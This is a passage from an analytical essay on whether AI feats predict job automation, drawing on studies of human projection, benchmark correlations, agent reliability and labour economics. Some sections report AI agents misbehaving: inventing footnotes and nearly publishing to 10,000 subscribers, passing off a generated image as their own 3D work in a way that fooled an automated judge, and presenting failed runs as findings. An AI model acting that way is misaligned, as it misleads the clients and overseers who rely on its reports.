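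Developers choose to show what their systems do well, which is some reason to expect *p* to be higher than *q*. But plenty of the work people forget is easy for AI. People who picture a lawyer in court, for example, may forget the hours spent summarising documents. Newman himself warns that AI may learn to do particular tasks sooner than expected, because they turn out not to need the general abilities people had assumed. The value of *q* also changes with every new model, so a correction that was right in 2023 may now be badly out of date.

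One small task that AI cannot do makes a forecast of full automation wrong, at least for that occupation, but it may make no difference to a forecast of employment. If shutting taxi doors were the only work left for people, few of them would have jobs.

### When naming tasks misleads

If forgetting is the problem, naming the forgotten tasks should cure it. The evidence for this cure is weaker than the original theory suggests.

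Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, tested 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States. One question described a cheerful eight-year-old who loves stuffed animals, and asked how likely the child was to hate some types of pets. Other students read "tarantulas or some other types of pets" or "horses or some other types of pets", which are logically the same question. Across all questions of this kind, the average answer was 56% with no example, 57% with a typical example such as tarantulas, and 45% with an unlikely one such as horses. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that typical examples barely changed the estimate, while unlikely ones lowered it.

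One explanation Hadjichristidis and colleagues consider is that people sometimes average the support for the examples, rather than adding it up as support theory assumes. A sceptic who names a serious obstacle, such as AI's inability to take legal responsibility for a company's accounts, may make the case less convincing by adding that AI cannot water the office plants. However, the researchers note that naming parts raised estimates in an earlier experiment about a trial, apparently because it reminded people that the jury might fail to agree. This suggests that the tasks worth naming are important ones the listener has not thought of.

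Experienced people may hardly adjust their estimates. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, studied 32 men who had planned an average of about 26 searches for missing people. Planners assign a probability to each part of the search area and also to "the rest of the world", in case the person has left the area. This last figure matters because, according to Hill, searches drag on most often because the person has left the area and the planners were too slow to look outside it.

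Hill gave 32 planners a map and a fictional case of a lost deer hunter. Half of them judged five specific ways the hunter could have left the area, and their average probability that the hunter was outside it rose from 19% to 22%. The other half judged five sections within the area, and their average probability that the hunter was outside it fell from 16% to 14%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but only 11 planners showed the effect. Most planners gave the five parts a higher total than they had given the whole, then left their estimate for the whole roughly unchanged. Similarly, people who list the hard parts of a job may still expect about as much automation as before.

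People may also overcorrect. In the car experiment, Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting one branch into two made people think it more important. A related habit is to start by giving every category an equal share. An equal share was one-seventh, or 14%, in the full car diagram and a quarter in the short ones, so some of the rise in "all other problems" may have come from having fewer boxes rather than from thinking about what was missing. *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025) describes a replication by Ding and Feldman, with 603 American participants, of the main research on this habit. The habit held up in most of the scenarios, but of the 11 effects the replication estimated, seven were smaller than in the original research and two could not be distinguished from zero.

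### Lists of things AI cannot do

A list of things AI cannot do can correct a forecast that ignored them, but calculations based on such a list can support almost any conclusion. Suppose an author names ten obstacles to automating a job and gives each a 90% chance of disappearing within five years. If the obstacles are independent, the chance that all ten disappear is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the correct figure for each was 97%, that chance is about 74%. If the 90% figure was right but a single advance would remove all ten, it is 90%. Splitting one obstacle into two, each with a 90% chance, lowers the 35% to 31% without any new information about AI.

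An author could make a better list by starting from the job and asking several workers to record what they do for a week, including the tasks AI already does well, and how long each task takes. The times help keep a small irritation from counting as much as a day's work. The tasks AI does well belong on the list because a list of only obstacles leaves out the evidence for automation, just as a demonstration leaves out the evidence against it. Someone who knows the whole job may still think that AI could take over much of it, as Furman does of the White House economic staff he once ran.

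The author should also group obstacles that the same advance might remove, and leave room for tasks that nobody recorded. The fault-tree results suggest that most people will leave too little. Each entry should include a date and the name of the system someone tried, because "AI cannot do this" often refers to a model that its developer has since replaced.

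## Judging machines by what is hard for people

Someone who can prove a theorem can almost certainly add up a restaurant bill. People learn from experience with one another that anyone who can do something hard can usually do easier things too. Premise 3 applies this rule to machines. Under this premise, a machine that can do one of the hardest things people do can also do most other work, or soon will. This relies on human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for AI.

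### How one hard success raises expectations

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) starts from a model of how one person judges another. The observer believes that the other person has a level of ability that nobody can see directly, and that each task has a known difficulty. More able people are more likely to succeed at every task, and everyone is less likely to succeed at harder ones. The ratio between the success rates of more and less able people also grows as tasks get harder. Success on a hard task is therefore a stronger sign of high ability than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy task is a stronger sign of low ability than failure on a hard one.

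Suppose a manager thinks a new bookkeeper is equally likely to have high or low ability, and expects these (invented) success rates:

| Task | High ability | Low ability |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a hard tax problem | 60% | 10% |
| Entering an invoice correctly | 95% | 70% |

Before seeing any work, the manager expects the bookkeeper to get 82.5% of invoices right. When the bookkeeper solves a hard tax problem, the chance of high ability rises by Bayes' rule from 50% to 60/(60 + 10), or about 86%, and the expected success rate on invoices rises to about 91%. In this model, one correctly entered invoice would have been weaker evidence of how the bookkeeper will handle invoices, raising the expected rate only to about 84%.

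Now suppose the newcomer is an AI system, and the tasks people find hard are no harder for it than the ones they find easy. A good system gets 90% right on both kinds of task and a poor one gets 60%. Solving the tax problem should raise the expected success rate on invoices from 75% to 78%, as much as a correct invoice would. A manager who uses the table for people will raise that estimate by almost nine points.

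Dreyfuss and Raux let people project to different degrees. In their model, the difficulty that someone attributes to a task for AI is

λ × (its difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) × (its difficulty for AI)

where λ runs from 0, for someone who doesn't project at all, to 1, for someone who judges the machine exactly as they would a person.

### 414 maths problems

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, covering fourth grade to the end of high school. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong, and in August 2023 they gave the problems to ChatGPT 3.5. The chatbot answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people. A problem's difficulty for people did not correlate with whether ChatGPT solved it. ChatGPT got about a fifth of the problems wrong at every level of difficulty, and none of the human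 test-takers had such an even error rate.

The researchers then paid participants for accurate predictions. One group of 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person had done on particular problems, and another 911 people predicted how ChatGPT had done. On average, the second group expected ChatGPT to be right 80% of the time, which was close to the truth. But they overestimated it on easy problems, expecting about 90% on the easiest, and underestimated it on hard ones, expecting about 65% on the hardest.

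As maths problems got harder, participants judging ChatGPT lowered their expectations only about half as steeply as those judging people. They may have relied only partly on what is hard for people. Or they may have relied on it fully but thought ChatGPT was very good at maths, since the most optimistic tenth of those judging people lowered their expectations at nearly the same rate.

In the next stage, participants saw how ChatGPT had done on one problem and revised their prediction for another. Success on a hard problem raised their predictions more than success on an easy one, and the published estimates imply a difference of about 13 percentage points between the hardest and easiest problems in the experiment. Difficulty mattered less after failures, with failure on an easy problem lowering predictions by about five points more than failure on a hard one.

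This supports the idea that people infer a lot from success on a hard problem. But participants were predicting performance on another maths problem, always from a set of ten very hard ones, whereas premise 3 is about inferring from a hard problem to ordinary work. Some of the 13 points may reflect the similarity between the two problems, as Dreyfuss and Raux note.

ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and current systems would solve nearly all these problems. The finding is about how people judge, so it doesn't depend on which system they judged, but the mistakes they make as a result do depend on the system. If a system gets every school maths problem right, people who project human difficulty onto it will still expect it to do worse on the hard problems, but they can no longer overestimate it on the easy ones.

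### Handing over all the work or none of it

Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that an employer who fully projects human difficulty onto AI will never settle on using it for only some tasks. If AI beats people at the hard tasks, the employer concludes that it is more able than people and gives it the easy tasks as well. An employer who has never used AI gets no evidence about it, so a low opinion can last indefinitely. In a version of the model where AI improves over time, projection first delays adoption and then leads employers to adopt too much.

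In an experiment, 117 participants assigned 60 maths problems from an easier set and a harder set, one at a time, to a person or an AI, and saw whether each choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants then decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind.

The best decision was to use people for the easier problems and the AI for the harder ones, which would produce an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving every problem to the AI would produce 13.2. For 59 participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers. For the other 58, the researchers called it a "black box" and described it without any human references. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI every problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The share who made the best decision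 was 55% in the Morgan group and 73% in the black-box group.

Even with Morgan, more than half found the right division of labour, so only a minority of these participants projected fully. The groups were small. An earlier round with 309 people also found that fewer handed everything to the black box, but it did not find that more people made the best decision. Many of them had misjudged which problems were hard for people, and in the later round the researchers labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school".

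The black-box description also lowered people's initial opinion of the AI, but the groups still differed after the researchers adjusted for this. If this result holds elsewhere, comparing AI with human mathematicians may itself encourage people to expect AI to do everything else a mathematician can.

### Useless answers about baby food

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied projection in ordinary use, with a parenting chatbot called Dewey. Dewey replies with the closest match from a library of answers that people have checked, so its typical mistake is to give a good answer to a different question. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might be told where in the car to install one, or which baby food is best. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

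The researchers showed 905 current or expectant parents five real exchanges with the chatbot Dewey. Everyone saw three useful answers followed by two useless ones, and the groups differed only in whether the useless answers were mistakes a reasonable person might make. Strange mistakes reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, only about six people who had seen strange mistakes (1.3%) and 15 of the others (3.3%) used the chatbot.

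This experiment is about failures, so it can't show that people overrate impressive successes. It does show that people judge software by what its mistakes would mean if a person had made them, which may be one cause of algorithm aversion. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error. A user who knows almost nothing about how a system works may do well to start from what they know about people, because learning about the system one task at a time would be slow.

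### How far people generalise

The maths experiments all covered only maths. Inferring the end of office work from a proof is a much broader generalisation, and people don't generalise that freely from ordinary answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people generalise from a model's answers in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Their "human generalisation function" maps a model's response to one question to a person's belief about how it will do on another.

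For most pairs of questions picked at random, seeing the model's answer to one didn't change what people expected of it on the other. Seeing a model answer a question about a sitcom, for example, is unlikely to affect what people think of its arithmetic. The researchers had to search for pairs that did change people's minds, and collected 18,972 judgements across 79 kinds of task. A statistical model they fitted to these judgements predicts that a wrong answer will change what someone expects on another random question 46% of the time, and a right answer 32% of the time.

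These results count against the idea that any success by a machine makes people expect it to succeed everywhere. But no one in the survey saw anything as impressive as a famous proof, which may have a different effect because people regard mathematics, unlike sitcom trivia, as a sign of general intelligence.

Vafa and colleagues also warn that larger models can give users false confidence, but their evidence that better models mislead cautious users more is thin. They scored eight models from 0 to 1 on how well users' beliefs matched the model's performance. GPT-4 scored highest when users would rely on an answer they thought at least 50% likely to be right, and lowest when they required 99%. But at 99% the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, and the beliefs came from the statistical model, not directly from people.

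*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people expect an AI system to be equally good at different subjects. The 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI system. The researchers had matched the AI's accuracy in each subject to that of real people.

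Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to get three more questions right per set than they did, and another person to get 0.8 more. The two-thirds of participants who learned the true scores after every set came to see that the AI was better at some subjects than others, but they still expected its abilities across subjects to be much more closely correlated than a person's. When a weak AI did worse overall than they had expected, they lowered their estimates for all four subjects, including maths and video games, where they had at first underestimated it.

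Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. However, they chose language models separately for each subject to match human scores, so their AI's strengths and weaknesses could have come from several systems. It may be reasonable to expect a single real system to perform more evenly across subjects than that.

Using AI does not seem to stop people from projecting. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make economic choices, such as how much risk to take or how much to share, and then paid them for accurately predicting what GPT-4o would choose for a user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also tended to predict that it would choose as they had. Participants with more experience of AI predicted no better and projected their own choices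 about as much. These choices have no right answers, so the experiment did not test how people judge difficulty, but it suggests that projection is a broad habit that has persisted beyond the early chatbots.

### Moravec's paradox

Some AI researchers think this projection gets the order of progress backwards. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could more easily match adults at draughts or intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that about a billion years of natural selection had made people so good at seeing and moving that both feel effortless. Abstract reasoning, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and feels hard because people are still bad at it.

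Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that a skill's age alone doesn't explain why it is hard for machines. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He argues that the skill must also have greatly helped animals to survive and reproduce. The genome contains far too little information to specify the brain's connections, so he thinks evolution worked on the brain's design and on how it learns. For skills like sight and movement, there was enough time and selection pressure for evolution to produce very good methods, which AI developers have yet to match.

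Erdil also argues that people misjudge which skills are hard because they look at how much better the best performers are than everyone else. Walking across a crowded room seems easy because almost everyone can do it, while original mathematics seems hard because few people can. He suggests a rule that the further the best people are ahead of the typical person after the same training, the sooner AI should take over the task. If he is right, the feats that impress people most are the ones AI should achieve early, and they are poor evidence that it can do other tasks.

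In December 2024 Erdil predicted that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering and some kinds of art before the work of plumbers, surgeons and car mechanics. AI has since proved famous conjectures, while people still do the plumbing. This is only weak evidence for his account, because AI's scores in maths and programming were already rising fast when he wrote, and anyone who extended those trends would have predicted the same order.

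### Which tasks researchers talk about

Narayanan argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox, and that it seems true only because of which tasks AI researchers find interesting. Researchers ignore thousands of tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as playing noughts and crosses, and mostly ignore tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. They talk about tasks that are easy only for people, because those are good challenges, and tasks that are easy only for computers, because those are useful.

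A simple example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 100 tasks of each of the four kinds, so a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for AI. If researchers discuss all the tasks where the two differ but only five of each kind where they agree, 100 of the 105 discussed tasks that are hard for people will be easy for AI, compared with only five of the 105 that are easy for people. The paradox will look like a general rule among the discussed tasks, even though it doesn't hold across all 400.

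The tasks that researchers leave out are either easy for both people and AI or hard for both. Including them makes human difficulty a better guide to AI's abilities, which supports premise 3 a little. But jobs are also a selected set of tasks, because employers long ago gave much of the work that is easy for machines to software and no longer pay people for it. Paid work should therefore contain an unusually large share of tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. The selection effect that Narayanan sees as a flaw in researchers' evidence could be a real feature of the labour market.

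Narayanan also argues that Moravec's paradox cannot predict anything. Computer vision was a standard example of something easy for people and hard for machines until deep learning greatly improved it around 2012. He thinks people who now cite the paradox as a reason that jobs needing dexterity are safe may be similarly surprised by progress in robotics.

He suggests that AI may be limited partly by a lack of quick and accurate feedback. A program can play millions of games of chess and find out who won each one, but nobody can mark millions of legal arguments. Some proofs can be checked by a computer, so they give the same kind of feedback as chess. On this view, a great proof is good evidence that AI will do well at other work that computers can check, whether or not people find that work hard.

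### Do AI's abilities rise together?

AI systems that are good at one thing are, to a considerable extent, good at other things too, which limits the harm projection does. Epoch AI compared how AI models rank on different benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two maths tests, and almost as high, at 0.68, for benchmarks of different types. Someone who hears that a new model has set a record in maths therefore has good reason to expect it to rank highly in programming too.

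Researchers often summarise such patterns with a single factor, a weighted combination of the scores that explains as much of the variation between models as possible. Estimates of how much it explains vary widely. Ilić and Gignac's 2024 study of 591 models put the share at about 66%, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put it at 75%, using 156 models and ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* put it at about half, using a much wider range of benchmarks.

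For comparison, Krakauer gives 40–60% as typical for people taking mental tests. Kelly's participants may therefore have been right to expect AI systems' abilities to correlate at least as strongly as people's, even though they were wrong about the particular AI in the study.

Some of the correlation comes from mixing old and new models. Among children aged four to 14, shoe size and vocabulary are closely correlated because both increase with age, although neither causes the other. In the same way, a model from 2019 does badly on nearly every test and a model from 2025 does well, so any two tests will seem related. Both Krakauer and Epoch AI give this warning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study that found three related abilities (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) instead of one, with an average correlation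 between tasks of 0.56.

Krakauer finds signs that the common factor has weakened. On four benchmarks it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% after September 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before they answer. The newer models seemed to differ in how well they searched for solutions as well as in how much they knew.

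The fall to 64% is very weak evidence that abilities have become less correlated, because the later figure comes from four models. If four models had random scores on four tests, the largest factor would still account for about 60% of the variation on average. Krakauer says the sample is too small to confirm the change, which would be important if it were real.

After removing general capability from benchmark scores, Epoch AI found a smaller second factor, which it called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest on it. Models with high scores on this factor did well at operating computers and at simulated office work, and badly at vision and the hardest maths. The factor was only borderline significant, but it put some of the benchmarks that most resemble office jobs at the opposite end from the hardest maths. This counts against treating a mathematical feat as a sign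 that AI can do office work.

A gap like this may not last, as the sudden improvement in computer vision around 2012 showed.

Correlations also describe how models compare with one another, not how well any of them does a task. If three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on one test and 5%, 10% and 15% on another, the correlation is perfect, but all three are too unreliable for an employer to use on the second task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that a single number for each model predicts its benchmark scores well when combined with an estimate of how hard each benchmark is for AI. Someone watching a demonstration doesn't know how hard the rest of the job is for AI.

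Benchmarks built around particular occupations may help. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) describes a study in which, in most comparisons, such benchmarks predicted models' scores on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic job tasks, at least as well as general benchmarks did. The study covered only ten models, too few to show how much of job performance depends on something other than general capability.

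What people should infer from a feat also depends on why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

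If AI skills all draw on one general ability, a great proof means that AI has probably become better at bookkeeping too, even if nobody trained it on bookkeeping. If each skill depends on its own training, AI will become better at bookkeeping if someone thinks the training is worth the cost, and work with few customers or little usable data could lag for years. Epoch AI suggests testing this by checking whether models with high general capability also do well on a benchmark of some unusual skill. But outsiders don't know what developers have trained their models on, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual for a model.

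## What lies between a demonstration and an automated job

Even if a great mathematical proof means that AI has become better at bookkeeping, a system that has balanced an account once is still far from replacing an office's bookkeeper. It must succeed nearly every time, finish whole pieces of work without help, and do everything else a bookkeeper does. The firm must then find it worth changing how the office runs. Premise 4, that little stands between being able to do work and doing it in the economy, understates these requirements.

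### Twenty steps in a row

A month-end report might take 20 steps, from downloading the bank statements to emailing the finished file. If any wrong step spoils the report, and errors at different steps are independent, a 95% success rate at each step gives a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of a good report. A 99% success rate at each step raises that to about 82%.

| Success rate at each step | All of 20 steps | All of 100 steps |
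|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Someone watching a demonstration of a single step could hardly tell 95% reliability from 99%, but an employer would soon notice the difference. If a report takes 20 independent steps and an error in any of them spoils it, a system that is 95% reliable at each step will spoil about two reports out of three. At 99%, it will get about four out of five right. Steady improvement at each step can therefore make a system useful quite suddenly, so a high failure rate gives sceptics less support than it seems to.

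Independent errors are also a poor description of an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps using software tools. An agent can check its work and go back. Suppose it notices and repairs a share *c* of its errors before they do any damage. At 95% per step, the chance of a good report becomes

(1 − 0.05 × (1 − *c*))²⁰

If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 36% chance of completing a 20-step task without a mistake. Catching and correcting half of its errors would raise its chance of success to 60%. Correcting four-fifths of them would raise it to 82%, the same as if it had been 99% reliable at each step. People also depend on catching their own errors. A bookkeeper who mistypes one figure in 20 can still produce correct accounts, because when the totals don't match, the bookkeeper looks for the reason.

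Some errors are hard to catch. An agent that misreads its instructions at the first of 20 steps can do the other 19 perfectly, check them all against its misreading and find nothing wrong. Other errors are hard to undo. Anson Ho, a researcher writing for Epoch AI, had an agent copy an article into Substack, a newsletter service. The agent made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

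If long tasks were strings of independent steps, doubling a task's length would square the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, allows a rough test by measuring how the company's coding agents perform on its own research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

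Longer tasks were harder, but by less than independent errors would imply. If errors were independent, the success rate on longer tasks would have been 21% (46% squared) rather than 35%, and in March it would have been 5% (23% squared) rather than 13%. Agents may have repaired their own errors, or researchers may have handed over long tasks only when they expected the agent to cope. Success varied more with the kind of task than with its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

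An employer also needs to know whether an agent fails at the same tasks each time. In the keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan points out that an agent with 70% accuracy might always do the same 70% of tasks correctly, or might have a 30% chance of failing at any of them. In the first case, the employer can find out which tasks the agent does correctly and hand those over. In the second, somebody has to check all of the agent's work.

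Narayanan's team measured this consistency along with three other aspects of reliability: whether agents cope with small changes in their environment, whether they can tell afterwards if they got a task right, and how much harm their failures do. Across models released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This is good evidence against premise 4, because a benchmark record normally reports accuracy alone. But the talk dates from July 2026, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

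### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests agents on complete pieces of paid work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, built it from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. The median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200, according to Scale AI.

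An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and has to deliver the finished product. Human evaluators compare its work with a paid professional's and judge whether the client would accept it. In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Claude Fable 5's version looked much better than those from earlier AI models, but on closer inspection the prongs were crude, and it would not have passed as finished work.

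When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Fable 5, or about 38 projects. That is the latest figure on the index's site. But Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, citing Anthropic's comparison of models.

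In June, even Scale AI's Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who is close to the index, expected no rapid improvement, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026). Sehwag considered reliability the bottleneck, because agents could do parts of a project but had trouble understanding the instructions, completing every component and fitting the components together. The best score was then 4.17%, and it nearly quadrupled within weeks.

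Part of the increase may have come from how the researchers set up the agents. Each agent in the July round had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it approved the work or the money ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models. The Center for AI Safety found the second agent especially useful and plans to study the effect of spending later, so nobody yet knows how much of the increase came from better models.

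Employers can use critics too, but they have to pay for the failures. If Fable 5 had spent its whole budget on every attempt, each accepted project would have cost about $950 in computing, compared with an average of about $600 for the professionals' work. The actual cost was lower because many attempts stopped before the limit, and a client could reduce it further by sending the agent only the kinds of project it does well. Even so, a client may save nothing at a 15.8% success rate, but could save a lot if the same agent succeeded 80% of the time.

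A critic can only send back errors it notices. The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older AI models. It was far too lenient on newer ones, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when people accepted 6.25%. People must therefore have rejected at least 65% of the projects the judge accepted. In one case, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that came from an image generator, not from its own crude 3D model. A judge would have to open the 3D model to catch this. If critics have the same weakness, *c* in the repair formula will be low for work of this kind.

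On the index, agents were no less successful at projects that took people longer. They still cannot do some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to which kinds of project an agent can do. Within one kind of work, longer projects could still be harder, but a few dozen successes are too few to tell.

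Other tests of professional work give much higher scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 73.5% in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting, but Hinchcliffe puts its RLI score at about 21.3%. Someone who heard only the first number would think AI was much closer to doing people's jobs than someone who heard only the second. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) warns that the tasks in both tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do everything in a profession.

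### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

Ho's attempt to copy an article was one of three tests he ran on his own work at Epoch AI in February 2026. He also asked agents to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model and to write a newsletter article from data he supplied. All three attempts failed. The website worked, but many of its predictions were wrong. After about 40 comments from him, the newsletter article still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. He gave AI an even chance of succeeding at the website by late 2027, at moving an article between services by mid-2028, and at writing an article by around the start of 2029.

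He does not expect to lose his job on the last of those dates. As AI takes over some tasks, he expects to spend his time on others, including some that nobody currently considers the hard part. For example, if an AI system writes better podcast questions than the staff do, the hard part becomes asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He thinks this can continue for a surprisingly long time, though he still expects AI to be able to do his whole job a few years after 2029.

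By October Epoch had turned his experiment into a regular test on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements for a human employee's work on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these results if a colleague had submitted it. In one, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment that limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, a mistake that rechecking the calculations would not have exposed.

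*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two that led Epoch AI's index of general capability, and none met the standard for employees.

These failures partly result from how Epoch chooses the tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the testers drop every task that AI learns to do, the models will keep failing the test until people have hardly any of the job left to do. The results show what people still have to do, but not how much of their former work AI has taken over.

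### Faster coding and few extra releases

Software development shows that a whole job may speed up only a little when AI transforms one part of it. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026.

Narayanan's account of the work offers an explanation. Developers first decide what to build, then write and debug the code, then deliver it, which includes testing it, fitting it into a customer's systems and answering for what it does. In the AI as Normal Technology keynote he estimates that writing and debugging was only about a third of the work to begin with. If AI makes that third *k* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, developers' total output is multiplied by

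1 / (2/3 + 1/(3*k*))

A 180% rise in coding activity corresponds to a *k* of 2.8, which gives 1.27, or 27% more output. That is close to the 30% rise in releases, but the match may be luck, because Narayanan's estimate of one third is rough, 180% is the top of a range, and more coding activity is not quite the same as faster coding.

Coding is a third of a software developer's work, so even if it took no time, output would rise by only half. That limit applies only if AI doesn't help with the other two-thirds, and developers already use agents to write tests. Narayanan thinks the other parts may grow as coding shrinks, because someone has to understand and take responsibility for much more code.

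### The last task left to people

When machines do most of a job, the part they can't do may keep the worker employed and even make that worker more valuable. Economists call this the O-ring argument, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, the value of a product depends on the quality of all the tasks that go into it, multiplied together:

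*Y* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

where each *q* runs from 0 for a ruined task to 1 for a perfect one. As with the 20 steps, one bad task can spoil everything.

Suppose a job has five tasks and a worker does each with a quality of 0.9. Multiplying these qualities gives the product a value of 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If machines take over four of the tasks and do them at 0.99, the value rises to about 0.86. Hiring someone who does the fifth task at 0.95 would then add 0.048, nearly 50% more than the 0.033 that the same improvement would have added when people did the whole job. The better the machines get at the other four tasks, the more a firm gains from having a better worker do the fifth.

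How many people keep their jobs depends on demand. If the five tasks each took a day and machines now do four of them almost instantly, one worker can produce five times as much. The firm needs as many workers as before only if customers buy five times as much. If they buy twice as much, it needs 40% as many. Narayanan gives the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. The number of tellers in the United States later fell as customers moved to online banking and had less need for branches.

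Freelance work may show some of the same growth in demand. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. The O-ring argument would lead us to expect this. However, the budgets of advertised projects don't reflect work that clients have stopped advertising because they now do it with AI.

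Whether the worker's pay rises too depends on how much expertise the remaining task takes, as Autor and Thompson argue.

The O-ring argument fails once a machine can also do the fifth task. A person working at 0.9 alongside machines at 0.99 then lowers the value of the product from 0.95 to 0.86, and the better the other machines are, the more value the firm loses by keeping that person. In this model, a worker can be at their most valuable just before a machine replaces them. Stable jobs and rising pay in an occupation are therefore weak evidence that it will stay safe from automation for long.

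### What it costs to use the machine

A firm will not automate a task just because a machine can do it. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. They compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. A video of a robot folding laundry is evidence that robots can do the task, but it is hardly evidence that they can do it at a competitive cost.

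Software agents are far cheaper to copy and install than robots, so a similar forecast for office work would probably be too slow. But running them can be expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. That may be a good investment for a company racing to improve its models, but few firms would pay it to process invoices. As models get cheaper, adoption depends less on price and more on how much a firm has to change before it can use them.

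### Decades of adaptation or a few years

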